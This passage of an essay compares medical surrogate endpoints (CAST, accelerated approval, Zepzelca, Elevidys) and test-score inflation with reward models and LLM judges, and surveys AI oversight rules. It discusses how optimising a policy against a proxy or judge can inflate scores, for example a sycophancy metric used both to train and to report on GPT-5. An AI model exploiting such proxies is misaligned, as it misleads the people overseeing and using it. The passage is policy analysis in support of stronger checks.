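assuming that every check finds the fault. With a check that costs $500, a weekly failure probability of 1 percent and a weekly loss of $2,000, the interval is about seven weeks. If harder optimisation raises the probability to 10 percent, it falls to just over two. For a minor feature with a failure probability of 0.1 percent and a weekly loss of $20, it is more than four years, by which time the developer may have retired the feature.

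Leaving a proxy unchecked can be rational, especially when it has a good record. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a surrogate index for revenue over 18 months. The researchers waited for the actual revenue and found that, after the first month, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on the real figures. A company with this result could reasonably use the index for similar decisions without waiting 18 months each time. But the result doesn't extend to every short-term measure. When the researchers chose whom to target using revenue from the first one to six months directly, they did not detectably improve on existing practice.

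The true failure rate per check, p, is hard to know. After 20 checks in a row with no fault, p could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out the example's break-even rate of 1.9 percent would take about 160 checks in a row with no fault, so few developers could justify ending the checks on their record alone. They would also need reasons to expect little change, such as a fixed judge and a policy that is no longer in training.

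## How institutions keep a proxy tied to outcomes

When weighing the cost of a check against the loss it might prevent, a developer usually counts only its own losses. If users bear most of the harm, the developer may decide that checking isn't worth the money even when users would gain from it. Someone else then needs the power to demand the check. Medicine has the most developed rules for this, since drug trials often rely on proxies and patients can die when a proxy is unreliable.

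A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory or physical measure that researchers use in place of an outcome such as survival. For example, they use cholesterol in place of heart attacks and tumour size in place of length of life. A tumour may shrink within weeks, while a difference in survival can take years to appear, so surrogates make trials shorter and smaller.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a trial that measures only a marker can answer a question about the outcome. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for evaluating surrogates, his definition requires that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The central condition is

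risk of the outcome, given marker and treatment = risk of the outcome, given marker alone.

Once a doctor knows a patient's marker, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the doctor's estimate of the risk. The marker must also predict the outcome, and the treatment must change the marker in a way that changes the average risk.

The same condition makes sense for a reward model. Once we know an answer's score, also knowing which policy wrote it should not help us predict its quality. The residual test for LLM judges checks whether this holds on average.

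Medical researchers often apply the criteria as four statistical tests, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists as follows:

1. The treatment improves the outcome.
2. The treatment improves the marker.
3. The marker and the outcome are correlated.
4. After researchers adjust for the marker, the treatment has no statistically significant effect on the outcome.

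A small trial can pass the fourth test just because it has too few patients to detect an effect. The first test requires a trial that has already measured the outcome, so researchers can't use the criteria to avoid measuring it the first time. The criteria also apply only to the treatment in that trial, and the next drug may act on the body differently. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

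### The surrogate paradox

Suppose 600 of 1,000 heart patients have frequent extra heartbeats. Within a year, 10 percent of those 600 die, compared with 4 percent of the other 400, for a total of 76 deaths. Three drugs each reduce the number of patients with frequent extra heartbeats from 600 to 200.

| Treatment | Patients with extra beats | Death rate with extra beats | Death rate without | Deaths per 1,000 |
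|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 600 | 10% | 4% | 76 |
| Drug A | 200 | 10% | 4% | 52 |
| Drug B | 200 | 10% | 7% | 76 |
| Drug C | 200 | 15% | 9% | 102 |

Drug A works entirely through the marker, and Prentice's central condition holds. The drug lowers the risk of death from 10 percent to 4 percent in 400 patients, preventing 24 deaths.

In the drug B example, damaged heart muscle causes both the extra beats and the deaths. The drug stops the extra beats in 400 patients but leaves the damage, so their risk of death is still 10 percent and the drug saves no one. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria does not account for such shared causes.

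Drug C prevents deaths as drug A does, but it is also toxic and adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk of death. It improves the marker, and patients with a better marker die less often, but 26 more people die on the drug than on the placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this combination the "surrogate paradox".

Only the deaths distinguish the three drugs. A trial that counted only extra beats would give them all the same result, and checking that patients with extra beats die more often wouldn't help, because that is true in every row.

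### The CAST trial

Drug C has real counterparts. People who have extra beats from the heart's lower chambers after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed a sensible treatment. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, records that 27 clinical centres began randomising patients in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

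Doctors first gave patients one of three drugs openly to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, which served as the marker. By March 1989 a drug had done so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients went on to the randomised comparison, in which neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking a placebo.

In April 1989, the researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989). The final count was 63 of 755 against 26 of 743, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took either drug. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* gives the causes of death.

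| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |

The drugs increased deaths from the problem they were meant to prevent. The researchers kept testing the trial's third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped for the same reason.

Finding this harm took a control group and a count of deaths, because doctors could hardly have noticed it in their own practices. A doctor with 20 patients on these drugs would expect one or two deaths in ten months, compared with about one without them, and one or two deaths would be unremarkable among people who have had heart attacks. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were no more common with the drugs, so there was no milder warning sign.

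### Viral load in HIV

Some surrogates prove reliable, but a treatment can also improve a surrogate without extending life. HIV researchers at first relied on the CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell that the virus destroys. In 1994 the Concorde trial reported that people who started the drug zidovudine early had higher CD4 counts than people who waited, but lived no longer over about three years.

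Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, was a better marker. In the late 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began accepting lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval, after researchers had compared viral load with illness and death across many trials. There was also good biological reason to expect viral load to work, because HIV causes the disease and antiretroviral drugs stop it from multiplying. Most of the drugs' benefit therefore comes through the marker, as with drug A.

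Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) point out in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that surrogates predict a treatment's benefits but not its risks. Even with a good surrogate, then, HIV trials still have to record harms separately. Evidence that supports viral load as a surrogate in HIV also doesn't show whether tumour shrinkage predicts survival in cancer.

### Approval with a duty attached

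In 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can sell such a drug if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, even if the surrogate hasn't been validated. The company must also run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA grants full approval, and if not, it can withdraw the drug's approval.

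The proxy is openly provisional under this arrangement, but companies have little reason to hurry the trial. They can already sell the drug, and the trial might end those sales. Recruiting also becomes harder after approval, since patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might not give it to them.

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which Congress passed in late 2022, addressed both problems. It lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way when it approves the drug. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Accelerated approval*, reports on draft guidance about when a trial counts as under way. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the FDA looks for a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and patients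 already enrolling.

Companies have formally contested only three withdrawals. Two began before the law and took 11 and 30 months, while the one under the new procedure took seven. Three cases are too few to show how much of the difference is due to the law, but the shorter time is encouraging.

A recent withdrawal of a drug approval shows the system working, though slowly. The FDA approved Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. The confirmatory trial randomly assigned 724 people to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of it with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew that approval on September 30, 2026, more than six years after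 granting it. Zepzelca caused far fewer serious side effects than chemotherapy, which matters to patients with months to live, but the company had promised to verify a benefit, and the trial's main goal was longer survival.

### How often confirmation arrives

The table compares figures on what happened to accelerated approvals, taken from Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval*, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* and a study described in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). Some of the withdrawn and pending shares come from *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a compilation by the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

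| Approvals counted | Number | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, 1992–2024 | 344 | 54% | 13% | 32% |
| Cancer, 2012–2020 | 90 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| Cancer, 2013–2017, followed for over five years | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

The first row includes recent approvals whose trials have had little time to finish, so more than 54 percent will eventually convert. In August 2026, IntuitionLabs found 125 cancer approvals with verified benefit and 56 still pending on the FDA's lists.

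Conversion to full approval is an imperfect sign of benefit. Of the 46 cancer approvals in the last row, the FDA converted 63 percent, but only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, so at least nine drugs gained full approval without showing that benefit. Among the 90 approvals in the middle row, 27 had evidence of longer survival, 30 had none, and for 33 the effect on survival was unknown.

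One reason is that most confirmatory trials of cancer drugs also measure surrogates, many of them unvalidated, as a researcher points out in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). A company might win approval by showing that its drug shrinks tumours, then confirm that approval by showing that the tumours take longer to grow back. This resembles checking a reward model with an LLM judge whose ratings nobody has compared with people's. But a trial can miss a real survival benefit, because patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse.

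Confirmatory trials also run late. In 2022 federal inspectors found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials past their original completion dates. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 67 pending US cancer approvals that rested on trials without a control group, of which 18 were overdue. Other studies that the FDA orders run late too. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, cites Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer run a safety study of 300 patients. By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21.

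A missed trial deadline gives doctors some warning about a drug before any results arrive, provided they know about it. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 accelerated cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted to full approval and found that the drugs with the greatest benefits tended to convert soonest. The FDA's *Project Confirm* publishes the status of every accelerated cancer approval, and its *Ongoing* list shows the original completion date of each outstanding trial.

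The process seems to be getting faster. For cancer drugs, Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. Part of this may be an artefact, because a drug approved in 2022 can enter these averages only if the FDA resolved its case quickly. But withdrawals of cancer approvals have also increased, from six between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then.

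The FDA may not use its power to withdraw a drug. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, because the drug increased a protein that patients lack. Key FDA staff had thought patients would need at least 10 percent of the normal level to benefit, but patients in the trials reached less than 1 percent. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory data and was still selling the drug in April 2026.

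### A second test that nobody prepares for

When officials judge teachers and schools by a test, scores often rise, but students may have learned the test instead of the subject. Researchers can check for this by giving the students a different test of the same subject.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor, unnamed urban school district. The district used one commercial test, which they call Test C, until 1986, then switched to Test B. Third-grade mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year at the switch and recovered over the next few years.

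In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. They reported scores in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national midpoint for a third-grader in spring and each 0.1 is a month of schooling. The median school score in mathematics was 4.3 on Test B, the district's own test. On Test C it was 3.8, down from about 4.25 in 1986. Adjusting the 3.8 to more recent national norms lowers it to 3.7, so the official score put these students about six months further ahead than Test C did.

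Students might not have tried on a test that had no consequences. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style, a few weeks after the official test. Scores on the two forms differed by no more than a month of schooling. The students evidently did try. They had learned to do well on Test B's kind of question, and memorising particular questions probably didn't explain their scores on the official test.

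The results in reading were less consistent. The median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990, although its Test C score had fallen by four months since 1986. The study also covered only one grade in one district. But *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* later reported the same pattern, with considerable score inflation in several states that had quite different testing systems.

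*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the Texas state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texas fourth-graders rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, and by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Fourth-grade mathematics scores in Texas also rose a good deal on NAEP, and by more than they did nationally, so part of the state's improvement was real.

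NAEP stays informative mainly because nobody gains by raising its scores. It produces no scores for individual students or schools, so officials can't use it to reward a teacher. Trained consultants give the test instead of classroom teachers. Each student answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover more of the subject and is harder to prepare for. Students may put in less effort than on the state test, but if the difference in effort stays the same from year to year, it doesn't distort the measured gains.

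A difference between two tests needs interpreting because the tests may cover different skills. Koretz and Hamilton consider a simple comparison of trends useful only when the gap is very large. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, disputes the usual explanation, blaming lax test security rather than high stakes. But cheating on the official test is unlikely to explain the results in the unnamed district, because students did just as well on the researchers' own version.

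Education officials have little incentive to allow such comparisons. One district withdrew from the 1991 study weeks before testing because it feared the political risk of being identified. Education Week (2008) reports that Koretz and other scholars were often turned away when they asked to study state tests. Koretz called such a request "politically rather hard to do". An alternative is to include audit questions in the official test. IES's *Developing more effective test based accountability* describes a project to develop such "self-monitoring assessments", which can show which schools have inflated scores.

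### What makes a check enforceable

Examples from medicine and schooling suggest that a developer's checks would need five parts for others to rely on them. The table compares drug approval and NAEP with what governs the quality of a chatbot's everyday answers.

| Part | Accelerated approval | NAEP | Quality of a chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named target | A clinical benefit, such as longer survival | Reading and mathematics, as national experts define them | Whatever the developer chooses |
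| Deadline | A completion date for the trial, often missed | Regular testing, though not every year | None from outside the company |
| Independent checker | The FDA, reviewing a trial that the company runs | A federal programme | Usually the developer's own staff |
| Measure kept out of incentives | Only partly, since approval depends on it | Yes | Not reliably |
| Power to withdraw | The FDA | None | The developer |

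Both of the older systems have weaknesses. A state can ignore a poor NAEP result, and a drug company profits from a successful confirmatory trial. The profit motive matters less when the trial counts deaths than when it measures another surrogate, because it is hard to reduce deaths honestly without helping patients.

### What AI rules require

AI companies do much of the same work voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, runs tests before launch and predicts misbehaviour, but it sets the tests, judges the results and decides how to respond itself.

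Legal duties are strongest in the European Union. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it commit to evaluations with external validity, meaning the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. They also commit to monitoring models after release and, in many cases, to using independent evaluators. The Act lets the European Commission fine companies and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Enforcement is due to start in August 2026.

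On paper this includes nearly all the parts of accelerated approval, but the duties target large-scale risks, such as help with making biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. They don't cover a chatbot whose answers become less useful. The Act also calls for monitoring after sale in high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules.

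California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It too deals with catastrophic risks. It mainly holds companies to what they have said they will do, so a company can limit its duties by writing a weak framework.

Standards bodies have paid more attention to whether a test measures what it should. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance on automated benchmarks. It advises evaluators to define what they want to learn, which amounts to naming the target, before choosing a benchmark that suits it. The guidance is voluntary, and nobody has to show by a set date that a benchmark score predicted anything in real use.

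Two parts are therefore largely missing for ordinary answer quality. Nobody outside the company can set a deadline for confirming that a proxy still works, and few measures are kept out of training. OpenAI used a sycophancy score both to train GPT-5 and to report on it, which is like rewarding teachers for their students' NAEP results. Outside evaluators could keep a set of questions and human judgments that developers never see. They would have to replace the set regularly, since developers can learn from repeated results which answers score well.

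A customer can sometimes enforce a duty to collect evidence when a regulator has not. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared a protein from the brain, although the FDA's advisers had voted against full approval. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then decided to pay for drugs of this type only if further evidence was collected. A hospital or government department that buys an AI system could similarly make part of the payment depend on evidence from its own users.

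Suppose a supplier wants to replace the model a hospital uses. A simple contract might define the target as answers that the hospital's staff prefer, and give the supplier 60 days to show that the new model is no worse. An outside group would draw a random sample of real requests and have staff compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which. If staff actually prefer the new answers only 45 percent of the time, about 780 comparisons would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline. If the new model did clearly worse, the supplier would have to restore the old one.

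### Cost, delay and the missing outcome

At $5 per comparison, the 780 comparisons in that check would cost about $3,900. With expert judgments at $100 each, they would cost $78,000. A large developer can afford that but a small one may not be able to, so a uniform requirement would favour the largest companies. Regulators could base the requirement on the number of users or the harm a failure could do, as the EU does when it reserves its strictest duties for the most capable models.

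Delay is a more serious objection, since waiting also harms people. By one estimate that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, accelerated cancer approvals had given 911,000 patients 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. The FDA responds by letting patients have the drug while the trial continues. Developers could likewise release a new model while testing continues, provided they can still go back to the old one. They should also keep some users on the old model for a while, because they will have no comparison group once everyone has switched. The 2022 law addresses the same problem by letting the FDA require trials to start before approval.

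AI models also change much faster than drugs. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 four months after GPT-5.1, so by the end of a year-long study of users, few people would still be using the model studied. Such a study could still be useful if it tested something developers often reuse across models, such as a reward model, an LLM judge or training data. Evidence that one of these was a poor guide to outcomes would also apply to the next model. The duty to confirm should therefore cover the grader as well as the model.

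The hardest objection is that people disagree about what counts as a helpful answer. Deaths are easy to count, but helpfulness is harder to measure because users want different things from a chatbot and may be pleased by an answer that harms them later. An official definition of helpfulness could make matters worse if every developer trained for it.

Medicine has this problem too when it can't count deaths. Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, Elevidys, failed its confirmatory trial. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated children improved by 2.6 points and untreated children by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parents and patient groups argued that gains on other measures, such as how quickly a child could stand up, mattered more to them. The trial wasn't designed to test those measures, so choosing them afterwards made it much easier to claim success.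 The FDA granted full approval for children who could walk, and several patients later died of liver failure.

Naming the outcome in advance would have made clear what the company had failed to show, though it would not have settled what families ought to value. A developer can choose an outcome for each use without defining helpfulness in general. For a coding assistant, it might be whether maintainers accept the code, and for customer service, whether the customer has to come back with the same problem. For open-ended conversation, which is harder, a developer might have to report several outcomes, such as users' ratings after a month and independent judgments of accuracy, and say beforehand which result would make it withdraw the model.
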